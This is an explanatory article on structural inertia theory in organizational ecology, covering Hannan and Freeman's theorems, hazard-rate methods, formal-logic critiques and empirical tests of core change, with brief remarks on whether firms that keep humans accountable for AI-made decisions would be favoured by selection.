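# Structural inertia in organizational ecology, and whether selection favors firms that keep humans in control

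## What is organizational ecology, and why does inertia matter to it?

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies how the mix of organizations in a society changes over time. It applies models from population biology and human demography to newspapers, labor unions, breweries, banks and many other kinds of organization. Researchers study how often people found new organizations of each kind, how often existing ones fail, and how often one kind turns into another. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, describe the field's classical main tenet that existing organizations face strong pressure to stay as they are, so populations of organizations change mostly through births and deaths. Ecologists call this resistance to change structural inertia.

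### Adaptation and replacement

Suppose a country has 1,000 grocers in 1950, and 900 of them serve customers over a counter. In 1980 it again has 1,000 grocers, but 900 of them are self-service. (The figures are invented.) The counter grocers may have rebuilt their shops, which is adaptation. Or they may have closed while newcomers opened self-service shops, which is replacement, also called selection by ecologists. Most real cases mix the two, and a researcher needs the history of each shop to work out the proportions, because counts at the start and end don't show them.

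In the 1970s most writers on organizations took the adaptation view, which held that managers watch the environment for threats and opportunities, choose a response, and adjust the organization's structure to fit. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman challenged this view in a 1977 paper, *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They accepted that leaders make strategies and that organizations sometimes adjust, but doubted that such adjustment explains most of the variety among organizations. They proposed to explain it instead by competition and selection among whole populations. According to a 2002 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, they were motivated partly by the question of why so many organizations fail if they can change so easily.

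The 1977 paper gave eight reasons to expect organizations to change slowly, which Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, list as four internal and four external constraints. Inside the organization, existing plant, equipment and specialized staff are hard to move to other tasks. Leaders receive only partial information about what goes on below them. Reorganization shifts resources between departments, so some will fight it, and the political conflict is immediate while the benefits come later and go to the organization as a whole. Norms formed over the organization's history also keep people from considering some options. Hannan and Freeman gave the example of research universities, which seldom consider giving up teaching when student numbers fall.

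Organizations also face external constraints on change. Laws and taxes make some markets hard to enter or leave. Information about the environment is most expensive in unstable times, when leaders need it most. An organization can also lose legitimacy by changing, as when a public university drops its undergraduate programs. Finally, a strategy that is rational for one firm may stop working once many rivals adopt it.

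To describe selection, Hannan and Freeman borrowed the equations that biologists use for competing species. Let X₁ be the number of organizations in one population, k₁ the largest number that the environment can support, and r₁ the population's growth rate when there is plenty of room. A second population, of size X₂, uses some of the same resources. The first population then grows at the rate

dX₁/dt = r₁X₁ (k₁ − X₁ − α₁₂X₂) / k₁

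and a matching equation, with the subscripts exchanged, holds for the second. The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much room one member of the second population takes away from the first. At 0 the second population has no effect on the first. At 1 an extra rival does as much damage as an extra member of one's own kind. The two populations can coexist stably only if k₂/k₁ lies between α₂₁ and 1/α₁₂. When both coefficients are 0.5, any ratio between 0.5 and 2 will do. The interval narrows as the coefficients approach 1, and at 1 it vanishes, so that one of the populations eventually disappears. Two kinds of organization that live on exactly the same resources cannot both last.

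These equations have no separate term for an organization that leaves the first population and joins the second, so the paper's argument depends on organizations being slow to change. If counter grocers could become self-service grocers whenever that was more profitable, the counter population would shrink even if no grocer failed, and it would be wrong to read the equations as describing competition and failure. Hannan and Freeman argued that a selection model suits organizations better the stronger the inertial pressures on them are, and they proposed to begin with cases in which a change of form is unlikely.

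Carroll (1984) repeats two of Hannan and Freeman's figures as evidence of this replacement in *Organizational Ecology*, a review of the young field. Of the firms on the Fortune 500 list of large American companies in 1955, only 53.6% were still there in the same form in 1975. Of the thousands of firms in business during the American Revolution, 13 survived in 1977 as independent firms and seven more as recognizable divisions of others. The sociologist Charles Perrow had objected that large organizations, which he thought mattered most, rarely die, and that society does not let schools go out of business. Carroll answered the point about schools with a historical count of American colleges in 16 states. Of the 516 founded, 412 had died by 1927.

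This is good evidence that organizations often disappear, including big and publicly valued ones, but weaker evidence that they cannot adapt. A firm can drop off the Fortune 500 because it merged, shrank or changed its form. Carroll also counts radical transformation as a type of organizational mortality, alongside dissolution and merger, which raises the mortality count. Later researchers on inertia had to separate change from death and study what happens to organizations after they change.

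In 1977 Hannan and Freeman treated inertia as a premise, which they supported with their list of constraints. In *Research*, a career overview, Hannan explains that *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) turned this premise into a theorem that selection favors reliable and accountable organizations, which tend to change slowly. Inertia, which had been an obstacle for managers in the earlier theory, became a by-product of qualities that help an organization survive. Carroll, who had seen an earlier version of the 1984 argument, thought it allowed organizations more capacity to adapt than the 1977 paper had, while giving inertia a more central role.

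### Populations, foundings and deaths

To test any of this, researchers first need to decide what to count. An organizational form is the blueprint that organizations of one kind share, a set of rules for turning inputs such as money, materials and information into products and responses. Researchers can infer the form from an organization's formal structure, from what its people do, or from what members and outsiders regard as the proper way to organize. An organizational population is the set of organizations that have the same form within some boundary, such as all the newspapers in one country. The boundary depends partly on the researcher's question. Hannan and Freeman regarded populations as useful abstractions rather than things that exist in nature.

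The founding rate is the number of new organizations that appear in a population per unit of time. Researchers measure it for the population as a whole because, as Singh and Lumsden point out, there is no organization to observe before a founding. They also have to decide what counts as the moment of founding, such as legal incorporation or the first day of operation, and how to treat attempts that never reached it. The records can be very long: *The Ecology of Organizational Founding* (Hannan and Freeman, 1987) covers American labor unions from 1836 to 1985.

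The mortality hazard is the rate at which organizations still alive at a given moment fail. A life table, which demographers use for human deaths, shows how to compute it. The table below follows 1,000 imaginary newspapers founded in the same year.

| Year of life | Alive at start of year | Fail during year | Hazard (failures ÷ alive at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Second | 800 | 120 | 0.15 |
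| Third | 680 | 68 | 0.10 |
| Fourth | 612 | 49 | 0.08 |

The denominator is the important part. In the third year 68 newspapers fail, which is 6.8% of the original thousand, but 320 of the thousand had already gone and could not fail again. The risk to a newspaper that reached its third year was 68 out of 680, or 10%. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.92) gives about 0.56, the share still alive after four years. With exact dates of failure, researchers can shrink the interval from a year toward an instant. If T is the age at which an organization fails, the hazard at age t is the limit of

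Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δ, given T ≥ t) / Δ

as the interval Δ goes to zero.

### The liability of newness

The hazard in the table falls with age. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe gave the classic explanation of this pattern, called the liability of newness, in 1965. As Singh and Lumsden summarize the argument, people in a new organization must learn new roles and spend time and effort coordinating them. The organization must also win customers from competitors that those customers already know. Hannan and Freeman adopted the idea in 1984 and added another reason, which is that an organization's structure becomes easier to reproduce as the organization ages. They also argued that a deep change can in effect make an old organization new again.

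Many early studies found falling hazards, but the hazard can fall even when no organization becomes safer with age. Suppose half of another thousand newspapers are weak, with a constant 30% chance of failing each year, and half are strong, with a constant 10% chance. In the first year 200 fail, a hazard of 0.20. The survivors are 350 weak papers and 450 strong ones, so in the second year 150 out of 800 fail, and the hazard drops to about 0.19. It keeps dropping as the weak papers fail. Singh and Lumsden treat hidden differences of this kind as a serious rival explanation, but note that one study by Hannan allowed for them and still found that the hazard fell with age.

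Size is the bigger problem, because new organizations are usually small and small organizations fail more often. Haveman and David describe a study of New York credit unions in which the hazard of failure fell with age until the researchers controlled for size, and then rose with age. They report a consensus, as of 2008, that failure rates generally decline with size and increase with age, perhaps with some bends in the curve. Hannan, a co-author of the credit union study, also says that controlling for size reverses the pattern. A raw curve like the one in the table is therefore poor evidence that age itself protects an organization, and the part of inertia theory that relies on this has weaker support than it had in 1984.

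### How researchers compare organizations that changed with those that did not

Researchers can't tell whether change is dangerous just by comparing the lifespans of organizations that changed with those of organizations that never did. A newspaper that changed its format at age ten had to survive ten years first, while the group that never changed includes all the newspapers that failed within their first few years. Change would therefore seem to help organizations survive even if it had no effect.

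Event-history studies avoid this problem by following each organization over time and recording the dates of its founding, its changes and its end. The researcher divides each organization's history into short periods, often a year long. A newspaper that changes when it is ten years old contributes ten years to the unchanged group and every later year to the changed group. If it is still operating when the records stop, the researcher counts it as a survivor up to that date and assumes nothing about what came after. Records of failed organizations matter as much as records of successful ones, so ecologists try to cover whole populations from the beginning.

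Suppose that unchanged newspapers add up to 2,000 newspaper-years with 100 failures, a hazard of 0.05 per year. Newspapers that have changed add up to 200 newspaper-years with 16 failures, a hazard of 0.08. The hazard after a change is 1.6 times as high. A statistical model then asks whether the ratio holds up among newspapers of the same age and size in the same period. In its simplest form the model is

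h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βC(t))

where h₀(t) is the hazard for an organization that has not changed, and C(t) switches from 0 to 1 when it does. The estimate of exp(β) is the multiplier, 1.6 in this example. Researchers add further terms for size, competition and whatever else they can measure.

Factors that researchers cannot measure may still bias their results. Organizations often change because they are in trouble, and organizations in trouble often fail, so a high multiplier might reflect the trouble rather than the change. Haveman and David insist that where poor performance drives both change and failure, the analysis has to allow for it. Since nobody assigns newspapers to change at random, the studies are only as convincing as their handling of this problem.

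### Slow compared with what?

In the 1984 paper, structural inertia depends on how quickly an organization can restructure relative to how quickly its environment changes, so an organization can change and still have a lot of inertia. An organization that needs five years to restructure has little inertia if conditions shift once in a generation, but a great deal if they shift every two years. Hannan and Freeman's example was the semiconductor industry. Its firms would have seemed remarkably flexible in most other industries, yet many could not reorganize fast enough to keep up with changes in their own technology.

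Newcomers are part of the environment, so it also matters how quickly someone can build a new organization. Apple began selling the Apple II, an early personal computer, in 1977. IBM, then the dominant maker of large computers, released its own personal computer in 1981, using a small team that worked outside many of the company's normal procedures. Four years is a long time in computing, but IBM still became a leader in the new market. Inertia makes an established firm more likely to be replaced, but the firm can sometimes succeed despite being late if it has money and a name that buyers trust.

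The same comparison of speeds now applies to firms that let AI systems make routine decisions with little or no human approval of each one. Such a firm may respond to its environment much faster than its rivals, but becoming one involves the kind of deep change that, according to the 1984 theory, puts survival at risk. The theory also holds that selection favors accountable organizations, which can document how they used their resources and give a consistent account of the decisions and rules behind an outcome. People have given those accounts for most of the history of organizations, so selection for accountability might also favor firms in which named people can understand, stop and answer for what the firm does. Or keeping people in that role might be an expense that competitors learn to do without.

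## Why would selection favor organizations that resist change?

Film crews and house builders often assemble for one job and disband afterwards. Such temporary teams can be cheaper and more inventive than a permanent organization. In their 1984 paper, Hannan and Freeman argued that permanent organizations have two other advantages. They can deliver much the same result every time, and they can explain how they arrived at it.

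They derived structural inertia from this in three steps. Kamps (2000) reprints their assumptions and theorems as a list in *A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building*, a doctoral thesis that applies formal logic to theories of organization. The table below paraphrases the ones that concern reliability, age and size.

| Label | Claim |
|---|---|
| Assumption 1 | In modern societies, selection favors organizations that perform reliably and can account for their actions. |
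| Assumption 2 | Reliability and accountability require a highly reproducible structure. |
| Assumption 3 | A highly reproducible structure comes under strong inertial pressure. |
| Theorem 1 | Selection favors organizations whose structures have high inertia. |
| Assumption 4 | Structure becomes more reproducible as an organization ages. |
| Theorem 2 | Inertia increases with age. |
| Theorem 3 | Death rates decrease with age. |
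| Assumption 5 | Within a class of organizations, larger ones have more inertia. |

In an invented example of how the first theorem is meant to work, hospitals in a region send blood samples to independent laboratories and drop any laboratory whose results are late or wrong. The laboratories that keep their customers have fixed shifts, written procedures and a clear chain of command, which also make them hard to reorganize. After some years, most of the surviving laboratories resist change, although no hospital chose a laboratory for that reason.

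### Reliability as low variance

Hannan and Freeman defined reliability by how much an organization's performance varies, including its timing, rather than by its average level. They thought customers, investors and prospective members may care more about reliability than about efficiency, and may pay a high price to be sure that a product of some minimum quality will be available when they need it.

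Suppose that producer A has an average output of 100 per period with a standard deviation of 5, and producer B an average of 110 with a standard deviation of 20. Output follows a normal distribution, and any period below 85 is fatal. The risk of failure in one period is

p = Φ((85 − mean) / standard deviation)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. For A the fatal level is 3 standard deviations below the average, so p is about 0.1%. For B it is only 1.25 standard deviations below, and p is about 10.6%. If each period is independent of the last, the risk of failing at least once in ten periods is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which comes to about 1.3% for A and 67% for B. The better producer on average is much more likely to die, and the arithmetic is the same whether the producer is a team of people or an AI system.

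The result depends on two features of the example. One is that B draws a new output every period. If B's output were fixed at its founding, a B that survived the first period would survive all ten, so B's risk of failing over ten periods would stay at 10.6%.

The other feature, the position of the fatal level, matters more. The two producers are equally likely to fail when the level is about 96.7, and A is more likely to fail when it is higher. If only producers that reach 120 survive, B has a 31% chance of surviving each period and A has about 3 chances in 100,000. Contests that reward only the best performers, such as patent races, are closer to this case. Assumption 1 therefore fits markets in which customers mainly punish bad failures, such as medical testing or banking, better than markets in which most entrants lose and a few win everything.

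### Accountability as a consistent account

Hannan and Freeman used "accountability" to mean the capacity to document how resources were used and to reconstruct decisions. They remarked that an accountable organization need not tell its members or the public the truth about what happened, but it does need a consistent argument that it had appropriate rules and procedures for allocating resources and acting properly.

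They expected scrutiny to be especially severe while founders are gathering resources, and again when resources shrink. Prospective employees want to know that the organization will manage careers in some rational way, and investors want to know where their money goes. Hannan and Freeman's historical example was the American accounting profession, which arose because British investors wanted assurance about how American railroads were handling their money. They expected the pressure for accountability to be strongest under four conditions:

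- the organization produces something symbolic or rich in information, such as education
- its work carries substantial risk, as medical care does
- it usually has long-term relations with its employees or clients
- its purposes are highly political

Accountability is less closely tied to a stable structure than reliability is. A lender that changes its rules every week but archives each version can reconstruct why it refused a given loan, so good records can partly replace a stable structure. But if it accepts one applicant and refuses a similar one a week later, it will struggle to show that it treats people consistently, even though it can explain each decision. Stable rules make consistency much easier to show, which is probably the best reason for including accountability in Assumption 2.

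### Where reproducibility comes from

A structure is reproducible if the organization has nearly the same roles, lines of authority and channels of communication today as it had yesterday. Members could in principle decide each day to recreate the structure, but Hannan and Freeman thought this unlikely and named two other processes that reproduce it.

The first is institutionalization, in which members come to take the organization's purposes and lines of authority for granted. This makes collective action easy, since nobody has to argue for the arrangement again. But people who value an organization for its own sake treat a proposal to restructure it as a moral and political matter. They may oppose it on principle, and their opposition causes delay even when it fails.

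The other source is routines, which are patterns of activity that members can repeat without designing them afresh. Hannan and Freeman took this idea from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who had compared an organization's stock of routines to a memory that fades without use. An army in peacetime, for example, spends heavily on exercises because it would otherwise lose the ability to fight. Since every routine takes resources to maintain, an organization can keep only a limited number, and it will struggle to do anything outside that set.

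Both processes support Assumption 3, because the same habits and commitments that recreate a structure also protect it. But they do not show that reproducibility always produces the same amount of inertia. Written procedures that a firm can easily replace may recreate a structure as faithfully as moral commitment does, with much less resistance to change.

### Could an organization be reliable because it adjusts quickly?

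Many organizations achieve steady results by adjusting what they do. A grocer calls in extra staff before a holiday, and a hospital opens a reserve ward during an epidemic. If reliability comes from such adjustments, it may seem odd to claim that it requires a fixed structure.

Hannan and Freeman answered that organizations that switch between structures can still have high inertia, because both their set of routines and the rules for switching between them stay the same. Their examples were armies, which have wartime and peacetime structures, and labor unions, which switch between organizing drives and ordinary bargaining. The hospital can open its reserve ward quickly because it has a plan, a list of staff and someone with the authority to act. This works as long as the organization has routines for the events it faces. When it doesn't, an unchanged structure may consistently produce the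 wrong response.

Critics of the theory focus on what happens when circumstances change. The organization theorist Lex Donaldson, in *American Anti-Management Theories of Organization* (1995), defended the older view that managers adjust structure to fit new conditions. Researchers in that tradition cite large companies that diversified, replaced their functional departments with product divisions, and stayed in business. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Strategic Management* (1997), David Teece, Gary Pisano and Amy Shuen described dynamic capabilities as a source of competitive advantage. A dynamic capability is a firm's ability to build and recombine its skills as the environment changes. On this account, selection in a fast-moving industry should favor firms that are good at changing.

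An ecologist can reply to Donaldson that a list of successful reorganizations leaves out the firms that did not survive the attempt, and that a switch to a divisional structure over several decades is compatible with strong inertia. Later work on dynamic capabilities provides part of a reply to Teece and colleagues. Maurizio Zollo and Sidney Winter (2002) described a dynamic capability as a learned and stable pattern of activity through which an organization modifies its ordinary routines. A drug company may replace its products continually and still choose among projects in the same way for twenty years. Its process for making changes is reproducible and may be hard to change.

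This preserves the link between reliability and reproducible structure. But if ecologists may look for inertia at any level, they can find something stable in almost every adaptable firm, which makes the theory very hard to refute. The theory makes a testable prediction only if they say in advance which features should resist change, as Hannan and Freeman did with their list of core features.

Hannan and Freeman also conceded to critics that in turbulent environments, the favored traits may change so often that selection has no consistent direction. Such environments may favor organizations that seize new opportunities quickly, an ability that competes with reliability and accountability. The first theorem is therefore strongest where customers' demands change slowly enough for a good routine to stay useful.

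### Age and size

Hannan and Freeman's Assumption 4, which they also used to explain the liability of newness, is that an organization's structure becomes more reproducible with age. If so, inertia should also grow with age (Theorem 2). Outsiders add to it because they come to regard an old organization as a permanent fixture. Reliability and accountability should grow too, so the death rate should fall (Theorem 3).

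*Age-Related Structural Inertia* (Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos, 2015) reports that researchers broadly accept that inertia grows with age in a population of organizations but disagree about why. Selection alone could produce the pattern. If the more flexible organizations founded in the same year die sooner, the survivors will be more inert on average, even if no single organization becomes more inert.

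To describe stiffening within one organization, Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos represent its architecture as a list of features. The distance between two architectures is the number of features on which they differ. Let ψ(t) be the greatest distance that the organization could move in one period at age t. It has age-related inertia if

ψ(t) > ψ(t′) whenever t < t′

so that the most it could change keeps shrinking. A firm that could alter four of its ten main features in its second year, but only one in its twentieth, would fit this pattern if the decline were continuous.

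Their explanation starts from individuals, who tend to resist changing whatever they have lived with for a long time. Staff turnover only partly offsets this. Suppose a firm replaces a random 20% of its members every year. Everyone is new in the first year, so average tenure is zero. A year later it is 0.8 years, then 1.44, and it keeps rising toward four. As tenure rises, members grow more used to existing arrangements and resist changing them more. Fewer features then change, so people live with each one for longer, which adds to the resistance.

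Hannan, Le Mens and Pólos also reanalyzed data on biotechnology firms' patents. They used citations to measure how far each firm's inventions were from its earlier ones, and found that older firms moved more slowly. This supports Theorem 2, but indirectly, because patents record what a firm invents rather than how it is organized. Also, as *Age-Related Structural Inertia* acknowledges, an organization may change less than it could because its managers see no need.

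Theorem 3 has fared worse, because studies that control for size often find that failure rates rise with age. Researchers have used inertia to explain that as well. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2011), in *Drifting Tastes, Inertia, and Organizational Viability*, use changes in audiences and market categories to explain why organizations generally lose their competitive edge as they get older. Demand for a product can keep falling even when an old firm is excellent at producing it.

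*The Dynamics of Organizational Inertia, Survival and Change* (Larsen and Lomi, 1996) used computer simulation to compare the view that experience and power protect old organizations with the view that age makes them obsolete. The two views are compatible if both processes operate at once. Reproducibility lowers the risk of erratic performance, while a fixed structure gradually loses its fit with the environment. Whether age helps or harms depends on how fast the environment changes. The 1984 theorem accounts only for the benefit of age.

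Assumption 5 is that inertia increases with size within a class of organizations. It gives no reason to think that a large restaurant is more inert than a small steelworks, because the two belong to different classes. The owner of a ten-person shop can reorganize it almost as quickly as the owner's plans change, because the shop is little more than an extension of the owner. The leader of a larger organization has to delegate, and then many people have to cooperate in any change. Hannan and Freeman left open whether inertia jumps at some critical size or rises gradually.

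### What formal logic found

*A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* (Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues, 1994) translated inertia theory into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", because gaps in an argument are hard to see in ordinary English. Kamps reports that the translation showed that the original argument for Theorem 1 was not sound.

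The problem lies in the direction of the steps. Let an arrow mean that an organization with more of the first quality also has more of the second. The assumptions in the table then say

reliability → survival
reliability → reproducibility → inertia

and the theorem needs

inertia → survival

The first two lines don't imply that inert organizations are reliable. An organization could be inert for another reason, such as having old machinery that nobody will buy, and deliver late every week. The assumptions give no reason to expect it to survive.

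Péli and colleagues repaired the argument by making Assumptions 2 and 3 work in both directions. More inertia now implies more reproducibility, which implies more reliability and accountability, which implies a better chance of survival. The theorem follows, but the repair makes inertia, reproducibility and reliability rise and fall together in every organization that is not reorganizing, which Hannan and Freeman had not intended. It also rules out unreliable firms that keep their old machinery, and such firms probably exist. AcaWiki's *Unbundling the structure of inertia*, a summary of a 2005 article by Clark Gilbert, distinguishes a failure to invest in new resources from a failure to change organizational processes. An unwillingness to invest can keep a firm as it is without making its deliveries more reliable.

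The original assumptions can support a weaker version of the theorem, about the average organization, provided that inertia without reliability does not reduce survival too much. Suppose that, of 100 organizations, 40 are reliable and therefore inert, 40 are inert but unreliable, and 20 are flexible and unreliable. (These figures are invented too.) If 90% of the reliable organizations and 60% of the others survive a decade, 60 inert and 12 flexible organizations remain, and the inert share rises from 80% to 83%. Selection has favored inertia in the population as a whole, although inertia did not help the unreliable firms survive. If inertia instead lowers the survival rate of the unreliable inert firms to 30%, 48 inert and 12 flexible organizations remain, and the inert share stays at 80%. At any lower survival rate, the share falls.

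Kamps then looked for other implications of the repaired theory. He gave a computer program seven assumptions and twelve background statements, such as that an organization cannot be both reorganizing and free of reorganization at the same time. The program derived seventeen theorems, twelve more than the 1984 paper contains. One of the welcome theorems is that larger organizations have better survival chances than smaller ones of the same class, as long as neither is reorganizing. Hannan and Freeman had needed a separate assumption for a similar claim.

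Another theorem, surprisingly, was that an organization cannot shrink without reorganizing. Suppose a bank loses a fifth of its staff through retirement and otherwise stays the same. Its greater age should increase its inertia, but its smaller size should reduce it. The theory avoids this contradiction only if the bank counts as reorganizing. Kamps concluded that the fault lay in the theory rather than the translation, because the formal premises closely matched the published ones.

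The translation also merges reliability and accountability, which Assumptions 1 and 2 name separately, into a single quantity. This matters for comparing firms with and without accountable human control, because the formal theory cannot rank two organizations when one delivers more consistently and the other gives a better account of its decisions. To predict which survives, researchers would have to separate the two qualities and find out how much a lack of each reduces the chance of survival in a given environment.

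Péli later returned to the theory with Pólos and Hannan in *Back to inertia* (2000), which considered other ways of formalizing it. In *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003), Hannan, Pólos and Carroll credit the formal work of 1994 and 2000 with showing that the main arguments are sound and filling gaps. That is true of the repaired argument. They also call this work largely passive, because it checked published texts one at a time and did little to develop the theory or connect its parts.

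First-order logic is also awkward for this theory. It turns "selection favors reliable organizations" into a law that covers every pair of organizations, so a single unreliable survivor refutes it. Sociologists usually mean something closer to a rule with exceptions. In a study of theories about age and mortality, Pólos and Hannan found that a new premise can overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. For example, someone who knows only that a firm is old may conclude that it is safe, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that its technology is obsolete. *A Logic for Theories in Flux* (Pólos and Hannan, 2004) develops a language for this kind of reasoning. The language suits the subject better but makes the theory harder to test, because a contrary case may be an exception.

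### Closed populations and open ones

Hannan and Freeman did not conclude from their theorem that real populations contain only rigid organizations. Selection may be too weak to remove the flexible ones. It also acts on other traits, so an organization with the right product may survive even if it cannot reliably reproduce its structure. Founders also keep adding new organizations that have had little time to develop stable routines.

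*The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2004) derives a theorem that median inertia rises over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organizations join. New entrants can offset this rise. In a population of five organizations with inertia scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median rises from 3 to 4 if the two most flexible fail. If two newcomers with scores of 1 and 2 then join, the median falls back to 3, even though selection worked against flexibility throughout.

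Under the theorem, selection favors inertia more strongly where organizations are intricate, meaning that their units depend on one another in many ways, and opaque, meaning that people inside cannot see those connections well. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2003), in *The fog of change*, give a reason. Leaders of an opaque organization underestimate how long a reorganization will take and what it will cost, so they begin changes that harm the organization. An inert organization is less exposed to such mistakes. Selection can therefore favor inertia even when inert organizations are no more reliable in ordinary times, provided that change is dangerous.

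*The fog of change* concludes that cultural asperity, roughly the degree to which an organization's culture rejects unfamiliar arrangements, weakens the selection effect even though it makes each change more dangerous. This may be because leaders who expect fierce opposition attempt fewer changes, so selection has fewer failed changes to act on.

Few real populations are closed, and in an industry with enough new foundings, flexible firms can remain common indefinitely even if few of them live long. The introduction to a journal issue on *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* makes the related point that the variety visible at any moment need not match the steady state toward which selection is moving. Finding many flexible firms in an industry therefore does not refute Theorem 1, because most of them may be young and short-lived. To test the theorem, a researcher has to follow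 firms founded at about the same time and see which last.

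## Which parts of an organization are hardest to change?

Hannan and Freeman did not expect every change to be difficult or dangerous. A firm can usually open a branch or merge two departments without much trouble. Their predictions of strong inertia and high risk apply to four core features, which they ranked from hardest to easiest to change:

1. the organization's stated goals
2. its forms of authority, along with the terms of exchange between the organization and its members
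3. its core technology, especially as built into equipment, infrastructure and members' skills
4. its marketing strategy in a broad sense, meaning the kinds of clients it serves and the ways it attracts resources

### Why these four?

An organization raises its resources on the basis of each of its core features. At an imaginary charity hospital, donors gave money because the founders promised to treat the poor, and doctors joined on the understanding that they would decide on treatment. The hospital then spent the money on operating rooms and training, and persuaded local physicians to send it patients. If it changes any of this, some of its supporters have a reason to leave.

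This explains why the four features are core better than it explains their order. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, point out that the ranking depends on assumptions about how much conflict, cost and disruption each kind of change causes. One plausible reason for the order is that changing goals affects more supporters at once. If the hospital became a cosmetic surgery clinic, it would break its promise to donors, doctors and patients, whereas seeking patients in the next county might upset hardly anyone. But a steelmaker may be able to rewrite its mission much more easily than it can replace its furnaces, so the order probably varies between industries.

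Peripheral features include the number of subunits, the number of levels in the hierarchy, and particular ties to other organizations, such as joint ventures and shared directors. Hannan and Freeman expected these to change as an organization grows or its surroundings shift, because these changes provoke little moral or political opposition. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, take the theory to imply that a peripheral change may lower the risk of failure, or raise it slightly at worst.

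### The university example

Hannan and Freeman illustrated the distinction with a university. Its teachers change textbooks constantly, and a new textbook affects little beyond one course. Replacing a liberal-arts curriculum with vocational training would be extremely hard, because the curriculum is central to what people think the university is and determines how it distributes resources. A philosophy department, for example, has its posts and budget partly because students have to take philosophy. If the university drops that requirement, the department has to fight to survive.

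Employment terms also make organizations harder to change. Hannan and colleagues note that tenure severely limits what a university can teach, because senior professors keep their jobs. A university can't simply replace its historians with nursing instructors, for example.

Real colleges have been more flexible than the example suggests. In *Exploring the Limits of the New Institutionalism* (1996), Matthew Kraatz and Edward Zajac found that many American liberal-arts colleges moved toward professional and vocational programs in the 1970s and 1980s. The shift did not hurt enrollment or survival, and often helped. A defender of the theory could reply that a college can add a business degree without giving up the liberal arts, which is fair for small additions but less so for colleges where most students ended up studying vocational subjects.

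### Core changes spread outward

Hannan and Freeman also argued that a core change usually requires peripheral changes, while the reverse is seldom true. A university that switched to vocational training would need new departments, committees and links with employers, but it could split a department in two without changing its purpose. Peripheral changes can still alter the core over time. For example, an evening school that opens as a sideline may, after twenty years, enroll most of the students and bring in most of the revenue.

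The word "core" already had another meaning in organization theory. James Thompson, in *Organizations in Action* (1967), used "technical core" for the part of an organization that does its main work, such as an assembly line. Managers protect the technical core from uncertainty, for example by stocking spare parts, so that it can run steadily. Hannan and Freeman kept the idea that outer structures shield a core, but they defined the core by what attracts support, and ranked technology below goals and authority. If a tank factory starts making tractors with the same machines and workers, its technical core hardly changes, but its core in Hannan and Freeman's sense does, because it has new goals and customers.

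### The Toronto test

*Organizational change and organizational mortality* (Singh, House and Tucker, 1986) was the first study to test whether core changes raise the risk of failure. It covered voluntary social service organizations in Toronto, which were nonprofits that depended heavily on outside support. It examined whether organizations that had made various kinds of change died at a higher rate, as ecologists expected, or at a lower one, as the adaptation view implied.

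The table shows the results that Kelly and Amburgey report. The result for chief executives comes from a companion paper on the same kind of organization, Singh, Tucker and House (1986), *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*. The labels come from Kelly and Amburgey and from a 1990 review by Singh and Lumsden. Singh also co-wrote both Toronto papers.

| Change | Label | Death rate after the change |
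|---|---|---|
| Service area | Core | Higher |
| Sponsor | Core | Higher |
| Goals | Core | No clear difference |
| Structure | Core (Kelly and Amburgey) or peripheral (Singh and Lumsden) | No clear difference |
| Chief executive | Peripheral | Lower |

The results for sponsors and chief executives fit the theory well. A sponsor provides resources and vouches for the organization, so replacing one disrupts that support. The companion paper found that outside legitimacy explained the deaths of young organizations better than internal coordination did. However, a sponsor may leave because an organization is already failing.

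The result for goals is awkward because the 1984 ranking puts them as the hardest feature to change. A voluntary organization can perhaps restate its goals on paper, for instance to suit a new grant program, without changing its work. The study may also have missed a real effect. Either way, the Toronto evidence doesn't show that the features Hannan and Freeman thought hardest to change are also the most dangerous to change.

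In a 1988 follow-up, Singh, Tucker and Agnes Meinhard studied how often 389 such organizations in Toronto changed between 1970 and 1982. In the initial results, every kind of change became more common with age, which contradicts the theory. According to Singh and Lumsden, once the researchers allowed for the time since an organization's last change, core changes such as a new sponsor became rarer with age, while changes of structure or chief executive became more common. This supports the distinction between core changes and others, but only under one version of the statistical model.

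### Choosing the core after seeing the results

How well the theory does in Toronto depends heavily on whether structure is classed as core or peripheral. If structure is core, two of the four core changes in the table raised the death rate. If it is peripheral, two of the three core changes did, and neither peripheral change did. The second classification makes the theory look much better, although the data are the same.

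A researcher with enough freedom to choose which changes count as core can make almost any result fit the theory. Suppose someone tests 20 kinds of change, none of which has any real effect, with a method that wrongly finds harm 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who then calls the "harmful" change core and the others peripheral is treating a chance result as support for the theory.

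Hannan and Freeman's list of core features restricts researchers less than it seems to, because "marketing strategy in a broad sense" can cover nearly any change of product or customer. Hannan and colleagues list tests of the theory that include changes in the ownership of winery land, how often a newspaper appears, radio station formats and bicycle designs. By 2003 Hannan himself, with Pólos and Carroll, had decided that restricting the theory to a fixed set of core features was unfounded, and they observed in *Cascading Organizational Change* that the restriction had not constrained researchers anyway.

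Researchers can at least decide in advance which changes count as core. In their study of American airlines, Kelly and Amburgey treated a merger as peripheral if the airline bought a similar business, in the same market or a new one, and as core if it bought a supplier, added a different product or entered an unrelated industry. An airline is still an airline after buying a rival, but may not be after buying a chain of hotels. The distinction is sensible, but applying it still requires a judgment about each case. Two later proposals offer a more general rule.

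### Counting the changes that follow

In *Cascading Organizational Change*, Hannan and colleagues judge a change by how many further changes it is likely to trigger. They describe an organization's architecture as a set of formal rules about matters such as who controls whom, how the accounts work and how people are paid. When one unit changes its rules, other units' existing practices may no longer be allowed. Those units then adjust, which may create problems for still more units.

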